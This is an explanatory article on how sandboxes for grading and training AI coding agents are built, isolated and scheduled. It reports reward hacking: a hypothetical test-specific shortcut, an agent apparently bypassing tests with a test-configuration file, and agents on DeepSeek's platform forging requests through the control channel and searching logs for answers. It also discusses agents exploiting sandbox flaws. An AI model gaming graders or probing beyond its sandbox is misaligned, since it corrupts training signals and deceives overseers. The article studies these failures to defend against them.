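# Sandboxed environments for grading AI agents on software tasks

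## What is a graded agent task?

A graded agent task is a computer task that a language model does on a throwaway machine and a program then marks. The task may be to fix a bug in a software library, correct a spreadsheet, place an order in a web shop or compile a program from source. AI developers use such tasks to measure what a model can do, and also to train it, by reinforcing what it did in the attempts that got good marks. Training involves too many attempts to mark by hand. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the service that runs such tasks at Amazon, reports that an average training run uses about 26,000 of these machines.

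An *agent* is a language model that acts in several steps, by running commands, editing files or operating a screen. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, sends its commands to the machine and returns the output. The machine is a *sandbox*, an isolated, disposable computer where the agent works on one task. Identical sandboxes start from an *image*, a stored file system that already contains the right libraries and files. The *environment* is the whole task: the instruction, the sandbox, the starting files, the network access the agent may use, and the *grader* (many papers say "verifier"), the program or model that inspects the result and returns a score. When developers train on the score, it is called the *reward*.

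A *rollout* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and its *trajectory* is the record of everything the agent wrote, ran and saw during the attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, calls these a "trial" and a "transcript" and distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the attempt. For example, if an agent finishes by writing that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

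The standard formal description of a task is a partially observable Markov decision process, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *OSWorld*, a collection of desktop tasks. The machine is in some state, and the agent sees only part of that state, such as a screenshot. The agent acts, and the machine moves to a new state. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in their experiments. A reward function then returns a number from 0 to 1.

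### One repository task from start to finish

Tasks built on code repositories show all the parts at work. The bug that follows is invented.

Suppose a small Python library turns a number of seconds into words. A user files an issue, the public ticket in which people report bugs: 5,400 seconds comes out as "1 h" and should be "1 h 30 min". Some time later a maintainer repairs the function and adds a test for that value. The repair is two lines long, marked here with plus signs:

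```
+    if hours and minutes:
+        return f"{hours} h {minutes} min"
     if hours:
         return f"{hours} h"
     return f"{minutes} min"
```

A list of added and removed lines like this one is called a patch. The maintainer's submission, a pull request, contains both the repair and the new test, so it can be turned into a graded task. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this for real repositories by splitting each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the *hidden tests*, which decide the grade and which the agent should not see. All other changes became the *reference solution*, or "gold patch", which is the known correct answer. The starting files came from the base commit, the saved version of the code just before the repair. The instruction is the text of the issue and any comments written before work on the pull request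 began. Later comments were left out because they might discuss the solution.

Next they ran the tests twice, once without the reference solution and once with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is "fail-to-pass", and shows that the bug is gone. A test that passes both times is "pass-to-pass", and shows that the repair broke nothing. In the invented library, the new test for 5,400 seconds is fail-to-pass, while older tests, which expect "2 h" for 7,200 seconds and "10 min" for 600, are pass-to-pass. Jimenez and colleagues threw out every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They were left with 2,294 tasks from about 93,000 pull requests in 12 Python repositories.

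The training or testing program starts a sandbox from the task's image and gives the agent the issue. In a short, plausible trajectory, the agent searches the code for the function, runs it on 5,400 and gets "1 h", edits the file, runs it again, runs the repository's existing tests, and stops.

In *clean-container grading*, which Yan and colleagues describe, the agent's work is graded in a second sandbox created from the same image as the first. The trainer compares the repository with the base commit and extracts the difference as a patch. It then applies the patch in the second sandbox, restores the official tests there, and runs them. Anything else the agent left in the first sandbox stays there.

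Under the SWE-bench rule, an attempt passes only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, with no partial credit. A test missing from the results counts as a failure, and so does a patch that still cannot be applied after an automatic attempt to fix its format. An agent that always appended the minutes would pass the new test but fail the task, because changing "2 h" to "2 h 0 min" would break a pass-to-pass test.

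The grader never compares the agent's patch with the reference solution. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) had often made similar comparisons, and Xie and colleagues object that such grading assumes one solution per task and penalizes correct alternatives. Running the patched code avoids this problem, but the verdict is then only as good as the tests, and there can be few of them. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test determines whether the reported bug counts as fixed.

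### Where the format came from

The format took shape between 2023 and 2025. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, packed them in containers with scripts that return them to a fixed initial state, and wrote 812 tasks. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them, against 78.24% for people. SWE-bench followed a few months later. In its first experiments, models received the issue and a selection of files and replied with a patch, so they were not yet agents in the present sense. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. *OSWorld* extended the idea to whole desktops in 2024, with 369 tasks and 134 different evaluation functions; the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people 72.36%. Terminal-Bench, first released in 2025, covers command-line work from compiling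 code to training models. Its version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each of which contains an instruction, a container environment, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Scores have risen since the early experiments. Anthropic's guide reports that language models went from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that engineers had confirmed as solvable.

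### Why the machine is disposable

An agent with a command line edits the file that has the bug, but it also installs packages, starts servers, writes temporary files and changes settings. These changes have to persist within a rollout. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes DeepSeek's sandbox platform, explains that later commands depend on the files, packages and services that earlier ones left behind. But the changes must not carry over into other rollouts. If one agent upgrades a library and the next agent inherits the upgrade, a test may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the second agent's work.

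Jimenez and colleagues at first handled this by using a separate Python environment for each library release and the version-control program git to remove one task's changes before loading the next. Git restores only the repository. When Yan and colleagues wanted to reuse grading machines, they found that running tests also altered installed packages, system and home directories, environment variables, the time zone and the list of running processes. Their service either restores all of these from a recorded baseline or deletes the machine, and by default it starts every grading on a fresh machine.

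Starting a fresh sandbox from a stored image is simpler. SWE-bench moved to fully containerized grading on 27 June 2024, according to the project's news list, and its *Evaluation Harness Reference* says this was done to get consistent results across platforms. The images need only modest storage when they share common layers. Epoch AI, a research institute, packed the images for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into 30 GiB and could then run the whole set in 62 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores.

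A disposable sandbox also limits damage. Agents sometimes corrupt file systems or use up memory, so Huang and colleagues treat everything an agent executes as untrustworthy. Sandboxes vary in how strongly they isolate the agent, from a container, which shares the host's operating-system kernel, to a full virtual machine, which is more isolated.

### Four ways for a grade to go wrong

A *shortcut* is a way to get a passing grade without doing the intended work, and using one is *reward hacking*. In the invented library, an agent could add a line that returns "1 h 30 min" whenever the input is exactly 5,400. The only fail-to-pass test would then pass, even though every other duration would still lose its minutes.

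That verdict is a *false pass*, a passing grade for wrong or unearned work. An agent can get one without trying to cheat if its patch contains a mistake that the tests don't cover. Even an empty patch can pass, as Yan and colleagues found on two SWE-bench Verified tasks when they checked for this before training. They also saw an agent bypass the tests, apparently deliberately, by using a test-configuration file, and their trainer now leaves such files out of the patch.

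A *leak* is any path by which the answer or the hidden tests reach the agent. It is a property of the environment and does no harm until an agent finds it. If the image of the invented task contained a later release of the same library, for example, the repaired function would be on the disk. An agent that copied it would submit correct code, but the pass would still be false because the grade was meant to measure whether the agent could repair the bug.

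A *false fail* is a failing grade for correct work. If the user had complained only that the minutes vanish, an agent that produced "1 h, 30 min" would have done what the issue asked but failed because of the comma. The machine can also cause a false fail. Yan and colleagues took the 500 reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified, which are the original developers' own fixes, and ran them under different conditions. Fifteen got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access.

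### What the grade is for

In an evaluation, a wrong verdict makes the score inaccurate. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each wrong verdict moves the score by 0.2 percentage points, so 15 unstable verdicts can move it by up to 3 points. That can be enough to mislead someone comparing two models, but it doesn't change the models themselves, and whoever finds the fault can fix the grader and regrade the stored patches.

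Training uses almost the same machinery. The rollouts run in the same kind of sandbox and a grader scores them, but then an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters according to the scores. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical problems and which Yan and colleagues use for repository tasks. For each task the model makes a group of attempts. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), each attempt then gets an "advantage", computed from the rewards *r* of its own group:

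advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce the text of that attempt again, a negative one makes it less likely, and a cap limits how far a single update can change the model. The group mean replaces a second neural network that older methods train to predict how well an attempt should go. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that the group mean is also a fairer baseline, because all attempts in a group faced the same problem and so its difficulty cancels out. This holds only if the problem was the same for every attempt, which is one more reason to start every sandbox from the same image.

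For example, a model might make eight attempts at a task it cannot yet do. It fails honestly on seven, which score 0, and finds a shortcut on one, which scores 1. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the false pass (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each honest failure about −0.38. If all eight attempts are instead correct and the grader wrongly fails one, that attempt gets about −2.65 and the others about +0.38 each.

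| Scores in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 7 fails | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 passes, 6 fails | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 passes, 4 fails | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 passes, 1 fail | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| all alike | none, or 0 | none, or 0 |

(These values use the standard deviation that divides by the number of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which one it means; dividing by one less gives ±2.47 for the extreme cases. Some implementations omit the division altogether, and the lone false pass then gets +0.875, with the sign unchanged.)

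The rarer a verdict is within its group, the more strongly it affects training. A single pass among *n* attempts gets an advantage of the square root of *n* − 1, so a false pass that is the only pass in a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, would get about +7.9.

The two faulty cases are worse than they first appear, as the last row of the table shows. With a correct grader, the first group would have held eight failures and the second eight passes. All advantages would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the task on that occasion. The entire training signal in each group therefore comes from one wrong verdict. A false pass also reduces the credit for an honest pass in the same group. Both get +1.73, whereas the honest attempt would have received +2.65 as the only pass.

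The advantage also applies to the whole attempt. *DeepSeekMath*, in the version that scores only finished answers, assigns the same value to every token, the word fragments a model writes. If an agent runs thirty sensible commands and one that uses the shortcut, all of them get the same advantage. When a correct repair is wrongly failed, training discourages both the repair and the careful reading that preceded it.

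Under this formula, a grader that makes the same error on every attempt does less harm than one that errs on only some. If it fails all eight attempts, correct or not, the compute is wasted but the model does not change. A newly discovered shortcut is more harmful because only some attempts use it. If all the other attempts fail, an attempt that uses the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65 when it is the only one of the eight to do so, and +1 when half of them do. Once every attempt uses it, the advantage is zero, and nothing in the group's scores pushes the model back towards honest work. The arithmetic gives only the direction and size of the push, so experiments are needed to find out how far real models come to rely on shortcuts.

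## What keeps the agent's machine apart from everything else?

A server that runs agent tasks may hold hundreds or thousands of sandboxes at once, sometimes next to unrelated work. The grades are meaningful only if each agent stays inside its own sandbox and nobody else gets in. This requires isolation between operating systems, a control channel that accepts commands only from the harness, and a network filter that limits which addresses programs inside the sandbox can contact.

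The agent's isolation depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages memory, files, processes and devices. Other programs use system calls to ask the kernel to do things such as open a file or start a process. A program that triggers a kernel bug can crash everything running on that kernel and, in the worst case, take control of the kernel. The types of isolation therefore differ mainly in which kernel the agent's programs call.

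### From a private directory to a full virtual machine

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process with a restricted view of the disk. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for training on repository tasks. Each task gets a private directory with a copy of the repository and a Python environment of about 100 MB. The process has its own list of attached file systems (a mount namespace) and treats the private directory as the top of the disk (chroot), so it can't reach files elsewhere. It still shares the kernel and some system directories with the host.

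With 128 sandboxes in parallel, preparation took about 24 seconds, against 89 seconds for the containers in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. At 256 sandboxes on one machine, the advantage nearly vanished, with preparation taking 116 seconds against 124, and whole rollouts took longer than in containers. Training worked about equally well in both. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 5.8% to 9.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the light sandboxes and from 5.2% to 8.6% with containers. The environments for SWE-bench Verified needed only 89 GB of storage instead of 605 GB, but this probably has more to do with how the comparison images were packed, since Epoch AI's container images for the same tasks fit into 30 GiB.

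The lighter environment changed some grades. Yuan and colleagues could not get every task to run properly in it, and for nine tasks they counted the test failures as passes. When they graded the same patches both ways, the light sandboxes passed 7 patches from one model and 11 from another that the containers had failed, and failed none that the containers had passed. Yuan and colleagues concede that the light sandboxes are less suitable for untrusted or malicious code and for tasks that involve the kernel itself. *Sandlock* (2026) makes a narrower case for light confinement, arguing that a container or microVM is excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. The design goal for its sandbox is to start in under 10 milliseconds.

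A container uses the host's kernel too, but the kernel gives it a separate view of processes and the network as well as files, and can cap its memory and processor time. Containers run most Linux software unchanged, which is enough for most repository tasks. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that the shared kernel is the weak point, because a kernel bug in one container is a problem for all the others on the machine. Huang and colleagues saw an agent cause a crash without attacking anything, when its search of every file from the root directory down triggered a kernel bug.

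gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, puts a second kernel in between. This second kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself, so the agent's programs have much less direct contact with the host. It still relies on the host's operating system, which is why *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks its isolation below that of a full virtual machine. It also costs some speed. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new network connection and an overhead of 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. Neither mattered much there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model. A task that compiles code or runs a large test suite reads far more files and would lose more time.

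Compatibility is the more serious worry for grading, since a program that misbehaves under gVisor can cause a false fail. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 cases from ten coding datasets both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. The engineers used AI agents to sort through the differences and contributed more than ten repairs to gVisor. One fixed a fault that had kept a terminal program in each sandbox using 96.6% of a processor core. Others added system calls and system files that real projects rely on. After the repairs, 86.91% of the cases passed in gVisor.

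Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor reduces correctness very little. This is true of the total, but results on individual datasets differ in both directions. By the percentages they give for each dataset, gVisor passed about 65 fewer cases than containers on Multi-SWE-RL and about 94 more on SWE-rebench. Because gVisor imitates Linux, it has no obvious reason to pass more cases than Linux itself, so unstable tests probably explain part of the difference. On Terminal-Bench 2, where all 89 tasks passed in containers, two still failed in gVisor. Some failures also come from timing bugs in the projects themselves, which occur more often with gVisor's slower system calls. An Android build that often failed in gVisor also failed in five of seven container runs.

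A microVM has its own kernel, so a crash stays inside one sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an attacker would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that imitates the hardware, to reach the host. Firecracker is a small monitor that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote for short-lived cloud programs. It gives the virtual machine little more than a network card and a disk, supports no graphics, and can start in under 125 milliseconds. Early versions had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with well over a million for QEMU, a common program for running full virtual machines. Kata Containers applies the same principle to existing container tools by running each container in its own light virtual machine, which makes it slower to start than a plain container.

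MicroVMs also need more memory. Each one runs its own kernel, and Huang and colleagues found that the host and every microVM can each keep a copy of the same file data. A microVM doesn't return memory it has stopped using to the host unless it is configured to.

Start-up time depends on more than the type of isolation, and a container does not always start faster than a microVM. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a system that restored microVMs from saved snapshots had one ready in 0.08 seconds. Their own service, Sandman, took 2.18 seconds to create a container through Kubernetes, which distributes containers over a cluster of servers. The comparison is rough, because the microVMs were smaller and about a fifth of them needed a retry before the first command worked.

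A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, so it can run operating systems other than Linux and programs that need a graphics card. It uses more resources than any other option, but it may be the only one for an Android app or a commercial desktop system.

### DeepSeek's four types

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, offers four types of sandbox, and the training or evaluation program that requests one chooses the type. The type with the least overhead, FnCall, runs a short piece of code in an existing container instead of creating a new sandbox, then cleans up as well as it can.

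| Type | Kernel | Cost | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FnCall | shared with other containers | no start-up for each task; containers are reused | short programs, compiling, code for graphics processors |
| Container | shared with other containers | fast start; at least 3,200 on one server | repository tasks, general tool use |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | its own | slower start, more memory; at least 800 on one server | security tasks, some computer use |
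| Full virtual machine | its own | highest | Android, commercial operating systems, graphics |

DeepSeek has run both densities stably, and the limits may be higher. The workloads differ, so the four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to the overhead of a separate kernel. The ratio is still large enough to explain why DeepSeek doesn't give every agent a microVM.

DeepSeek also runs its containers, including those for FnCall, inside a QEMU virtual machine rather than directly on its servers. If an agent crashes the kernel, the virtual machine goes down but the physical server keeps running. The agents are less well protected from each other, because containers in the same virtual machine share one kernel. Huang and colleagues limit the damage further by keeping different users apart, and accept that fewer sandboxes then fit on a server.

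### How commands get in

The model runs outside the sandbox, on GPU servers, so each command has to cross the boundary. A small program inside the sandbox receives the command, runs it in a shell and returns the output. In Sandman, this program is a web server that Yan and colleagues attach read-only to the task's image. The server keeps one shell open for the whole rollout, so the working directory and background processes persist between commands.

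In DSec, commands first pass through a gateway, the only permitted connection between the model's servers and the sandboxes. The gateway forwards them to a manager on the right machine, which passes them into the sandbox over a local channel. For a container, this channel is a socket on the same machine. For a virtual machine, it can be a vsock, a direct connection between the host and the virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker partly for its vsock, which lets the host control exactly which channels the sandbox can use.

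A web server on a cluster's network is easier to reach, and this left sandboxes at Amazon exposed. Earlier versions of Sandman blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes but did not check who was sending commands in. In a live test, Yan and colleagues sent commands from an unrelated pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers), and the sandboxes carried them out. Anyone with that access to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and therefore the reward. All 122 production training runs they analysed lacked protection against this. They saw no sign of misuse, but they had no request logs and did not audit for it.

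Sandman now requires a secret token with every call except health checks, and each sandbox has a different token. An inbound network rule also allows traffic only from the trainer's pods and the server the sandbox runs on.

The channel also needs protection from the agent inside the sandbox. Agents on DeepSeek's platform tried to forge user requests through it and searched its logs for leftover answers. Many agents have administrator rights in their sandbox, so ordinary file permissions do little to stop them. DeepSeek uses AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files and sockets a program may open, even when the program runs as administrator.

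### Where the sandbox may connect

An *allowlist* is the set of addresses that a sandbox may contact. With DSec, the training program specifies the permitted services or domains, and might allow the main index of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript. Small programs inside the kernel check the address, port and protocol of the sandbox's traffic and block anything the list doesn't cover. DeepSeek can change the list during a task, which is useful when setup needs downloads that the agent should not have later.

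Another method sends requests through a proxy, an intermediary that filters them by domain name. *Tracekit Box* gives Anthropic's sandbox software for local agents as an example. *Sandlock* argues for also filtering by the type of web request and the path on the site, which could let an agent read from a service but not upload anything. All of these filters control where a request goes, but a permitted site may still hold the answer to the task.

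For repository tasks, Sandman blocks all outgoing traffic except replies to incoming connections and traffic within the sandbox. A separate setup container installs these rules, and the agent's own container cannot change them, even though the agent has administrator rights there. The rules also block the cloud's metadata service, from which a program on a rented server can obtain access tokens. Two of the four groups of production runs lacked this protection. Yan and colleagues confirmed that unprotected pods could get such tokens but chose not to test what the tokens would give access to.

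They also found six pods that were labeled as cut off from the internet but could still reach it. Only a modified version of the software had ever installed the blocking rules, and these pods came from a version that didn't. The damage was small, since the six belonged to a test and all 2,540 pods that already had the label did have the rules. But a grader or researcher who trusted the label on those six would have been wrong about the conditions of the test. Sandman now applies the label only if it also installs the rules.

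The inbound and outbound guards together raised the median time to create a single sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. In a burst of 10,000 requests, the last sandbox was ready after 315 seconds with both guards and after 237 to 282 seconds without them. For comparison, the median container on DeepSeek's platform lasts 17.4 minutes, so an extra 1.5 seconds per sandbox seems a small delay.

### Is a shared kernel good enough?

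Developers disagree about whether agents should share a kernel. Sandman's agents run as administrators in containers on servers that also run other teams' pods, and no filter limits which system calls they can make. Yan and colleagues do not claim to protect against deliberate attacks by another user of the same server. They give practical reasons for this choice. Running a microVM for each sandbox would require either bare metal (a physical server with no virtual machine underneath) or nested virtualization (one virtual machine running inside another). gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that their outbound guard depends on, so using it to isolate the kernel better might have weakened the network protection.

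Tencent's engineers also wanted to use ordinary cloud machines, so they chose gVisor, which runs inside a regular virtual machine, works with existing container tools and exposes much less of the host's kernel. They reject microVMs partly because these "must run on bare-metal hosts". That overstates the problem, since Yan and colleagues ran microVMs on 42 rented servers with nested virtualization, although they did not measure how much the nesting slowed the microVMs. The objection matters little for DeepSeek, which has its own servers and can run microVMs directly on the hardware.

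Others think that containers are too weak for code nobody has checked. AWS (2020) listed isolation among the problems of Linux containers when it presented Firecracker. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own microVM, on the grounds that this is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough. *SideKernel* also ranks containers below microVMs, and notes that several commercial sandbox services use Firecracker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which capable models found and used flaws that its designers had planted. This is some evidence that agents could exploit a weak container, and a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often a model would get out of a well-configured container with no planted flaws.

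A separate kernel would not have prevented the faults that Yan and colleagues found at Amazon, because an unauthenticated command port or a missing network rule leaves a microVM as open as a container.

*SideKernel* sensibly argues that the right isolation depends on the threat. If a developer runs only its own model on ordinary repository tasks, the most likely problem is an accidental crash, and DeepSeek's containers inside virtual machines limit the damage. Sandman's setup is harder to justify because a kernel crash there could also stop the work of unrelated teams. A shared kernel is even harder to justify for security tasks, where the agent's job is to attack something. On one such task at DeepSeek, an agent ran its attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine, and crashed the kernel that its container ran on.

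## How are thousands of machines started, kept and removed?

A training job needs its sandboxes all at once, because an attempt cannot begin until its sandbox is ready. On DSec, DeepSeek's platform, a typical container job creates thousands of sandboxes, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000 within a short time. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues recorded 132 creation requests in one second when two training runs started together, compared with an average of 1.8 per second for that group of runs.

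After the burst, the sandboxes mostly sit idle. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime passed while the model was producing its next command. The service can't shut the machine down during these waits without losing state that later commands need. The waits can add up, and about one in a hundred of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasts more than three hours.

DeepSeek's jobs use so many different images that a server can seldom reuse one. In one week, the containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, which each hold a task's repository and dependencies. Within a job, the median container image served only three sandboxes. Amazon's training runs used far fewer images and requested the same ones repeatedly, often within ten seconds.

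| | DSec (DeepSeek) | Sandman (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes created | about 3 million a day | 3.13 million in two weeks |
| Most at one time | about 380,000 | 11,858 |
| Images | 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces in a week, for containers | 24 to 88 per training run |
| Processor use | at most 5% of the amount requested, for about 90% of sandboxes | 10.5% of the amount requested, on average |

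The DSec totals are for one unit of nearly 160 servers, and DeepSeek has several such units. Sandman's peak came from a test of sandboxes with only a tenth of a processor core each, so ordinary repository tasks might hit other limits before reaching that peak.

Other developers report similar numbers. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes up to 32,000 environments running at once on about 400 machines. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) claims support for tens of thousands of sandboxes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 3.6 million a day, though some of its mathematics tasks may not have needed a sandbox.

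### Choosing a server

Sending each new sandbox to the server with the least work goes wrong when many requests arrive at once. DSec runs several copies of its placement program side by side, and they get fresh load figures only periodically. If every copy chose the emptiest server on the list, thousands of sandboxes would land on it before the next update.

DSec's placement program therefore picks a few suitable servers at random and chooses the least loaded. It also adds its own recent placements to the load figures instead of waiting for the update. The chosen server then checks its actual capacity, and if it refuses the sandbox, the program tries another.

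When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80% busy, DSec sends some of the new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. These machines can run only containers whose image files DeepSeek has copied to the cloud. A 30 TB collection of these files is enough for 70% of container tasks. 200 cloud machines handle about 30% of the peak overflow.

Sandman leaves placement to Kubernetes, whose default settings put many sandboxes on few servers. This caused trouble with network addresses. Each server keeps a small reserve of addresses for new sandboxes, and a burst can use it up even when the cluster has plenty of free capacity elsewhere. Yan and colleagues created 1,000 sandboxes with the default settings and 1,000 with a rule that spread them out:

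| | Default placement | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Most new sandboxes on one server | 65 | 3 |
| Failed to get an address at first | 254 | 0 |
| Time by which 99% were ready after the creation request | 57 seconds | 8 seconds |

All 2,000 sandboxes eventually started. Spreading them out also required 263 servers to download the image first, while every server used under default placement already had it. Yan and colleagues ran the test only once, with the spread-out batch first, so changes in the cluster may account for some of the difference.

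At Meituan, the program that managed the rollouts became the bottleneck. Every exchange between model and environment needed a little processor time on the one machine where that program ran, and tens of thousands of environments overloaded it. The engineers kept a small central coordinator and moved the rest of the work to many controllers, each with its own group of attempts and machines. They also let environments start on any machine with idle processors. A separate scheduler prepares and recycles code sandboxes in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), on the training of a trillion-parameter model, also divides its scheduler into partitions, and reports 5,000 requests per second and a start-up time of 100 milliseconds.

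### Slowing the requests down

A burst of requests for new sandboxes can fail even when there are enough servers. Under Kubernetes, every new sandbox passes through shared services that check it against the cluster's rules, choose a server and set up the network. When an evaluation at Amazon sent its requests as fast as it could, it overloaded the checking service and disrupted other teams' jobs.

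Sandman now paces its requests with a token bucket. Each request uses a token, new tokens arrive at a fixed rate, and a small reserve allows short bursts. By default, each client can send 20 creation requests per second. If the cluster refuses a request because it is overloaded, Sandman retries up to 30 times, with growing and slightly random delays so that retries don't all arrive together.

Yan and colleagues also tried this on agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes. They had 16 client processes request 10,000 sandboxes at once. With agent-sandbox's default settings, 1,124 sandboxes became usable. Adding retries raised this to 6,459. With both retries and pacing, all 10,000 became usable after 576 seconds. Retries alone probably helped less because they send more requests to services that are already overloaded.

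Sandman delivered half of its 10,000 sandboxes within 116 seconds and all within 308. The best agent-sandbox configuration took 547 seconds, but the test conditions favored Sandman. Its 16 clients could send up to 320 requests per second in total, whereas Yan and colleagues capped agent-sandbox at about 53, and they say they put more effort into tuning their own system. When agent-sandbox ran from a single client process, it took 259 to 301 seconds, which overlaps with Sandman's times without network guards. The two systems therefore finish a large burst in roughly the same time when both are well configured.

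Pacing doesn't help when the shared services are down. In one group of production runs, nearly all failures to get a sandbox came from an unreachable checking service. In a second group, such incidents affected 12 of 39 runs, and only 69.5% of recorded starts across the whole group got a sandbox. This overstates the loss, since every retry counted as a new start. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of starts got a sandbox.

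DeepSeek's sandbox system, DSec, can create more than 5,000 sandboxes per second. It uses request services that DeepSeek built itself instead of relying on Kubernetes. The services that receive requests and choose servers keep no permanent record of individual sandboxes. Each sandbox's identifier contains the name of its server, so any copy of the receiving service can forward a command to the right server. DeepSeek can add more copies if the load grows.

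### Is a faster start worth paying for?

A service can avoid most of the wait by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them. Yan and colleagues tested such a "warm pool" for grading sandboxes in three pairs of training runs. The typical wait for a grading sandbox fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. But the warm sandboxes reserved processors and memory while idle, and the runs with the pool reserved about two and a half times as many processor-hours as the runs without it.

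The pool barely sped up training, if at all. Runs with the pool took 9.4% less time to reach step 24, but most of this gain came from two of the pairs, where the first step was faster by far more than the pool could explain. Over the remaining steps, the pool saved an average of 8.7 seconds per step, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Sandman therefore creates sandboxes on demand by default.

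The effect is small partly because Amazon's training is asynchronous, so the model learns from finished attempts while others are still running. A slow sandbox delays one attempt, but the model can usually learn from others in the meantime. Yan and colleagues traced which delays held up the training. Waiting for an agent's sandbox accounted for at most 0.9% of the time, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox for 4.5 to 6.8%. Running the tests accounted for 8 to 11% with one test suite and 38% in a group of runs that used up to two.

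*NitroBox* reports a much larger gain. Docker, the most common container software, manages all containers on a machine through a single background program. NitroBox has no such program, so each sandbox starts and stops independently. It also drops support for multiple users and lets sandboxes share files until one of them makes a change. It creates sandboxes 10.6 times faster than Docker, resets them 24.6 times faster and deletes them 19.1 times faster. Training a model with 32 billion parameters took 28.4 hours instead of 40.6, with the same pass rate on the tasks.

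Both results can be right. The NitroBox run had a concurrency of only 32, while Amazon's warm-pool runs each had 128 attempts in progress, so a slow sandbox was less likely to delay a run at Amazon. The baselines also differed, since Amazon already had a fairly fast service and NitroBox replaced ordinary Docker. A developer whose small training run often waits for containers has more reason to speed them up than one with Amazon's setup.

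### Building images in layers

DeepSeek's engineers divide the contents of a sandbox into a base image with the operating system and programming language, a workspace with the task's repository and its dependencies, and toolkits such as the agent's harness. These parts change at different times. If every task had a single combined image, upgrading the harness would mean rebuilding the image of every task that uses it. DeepSeek has 102,171 container workspaces, so one upgrade could require rebuilding about 100,000 images.

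DSec keeps the parts as separate layers and combines them when a sandbox starts. It uses overlayfs, a Linux feature that stacks read-only directories and shows them as one. If two layers contain the same file, the sandbox uses the one from the upper layer. The agent's changes go into a writable layer on top, so thousands of sandboxes can share the same read-only layers without affecting each other. Upgrading the harness now means rebuilding only one layer. The change to Docker took 30 lines of code.

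A simpler method is to pack the workspace and toolkits into a compressed archive and unpack it in every sandbox. Huang and colleagues compared this with their layers, replaying a recorded series of commands instead of running a live model so that nothing else differed. The job took 79 minutes with archives and 45 with layers. Unpacking also wrote about 5.5 times as much to disk, because every sandbox had to make its own copy of the same files.

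### Loading only the files that an agent reads

Even with layers, getting the data to the server is still a problem. The images and workspaces that DeepSeek used in one week took up more than 130 TB, far more than fits on one server, and most of that data is never read. Huang and colleagues found that a sandbox read 6.0% of the 6.0 GB in a sampled Python image. In the other languages they sampled, the share ranged from 4.2% for JavaScript to 13.3% for Go.

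For a burst of 8,192 sandboxes that each need a different Python image, the difference is large:

full download: 8,192 × 6 GB = 49,152 GB, or about 49 TB

only the data read: 49,152 GB × 0.06 = 2,949 GB, or about 3 TB

On a cluster of ten servers, this would be 4.9 TB or 0.3 TB per server. Both numbers would be lower in practice because sandboxes on the same server can share a copy of their common layers.

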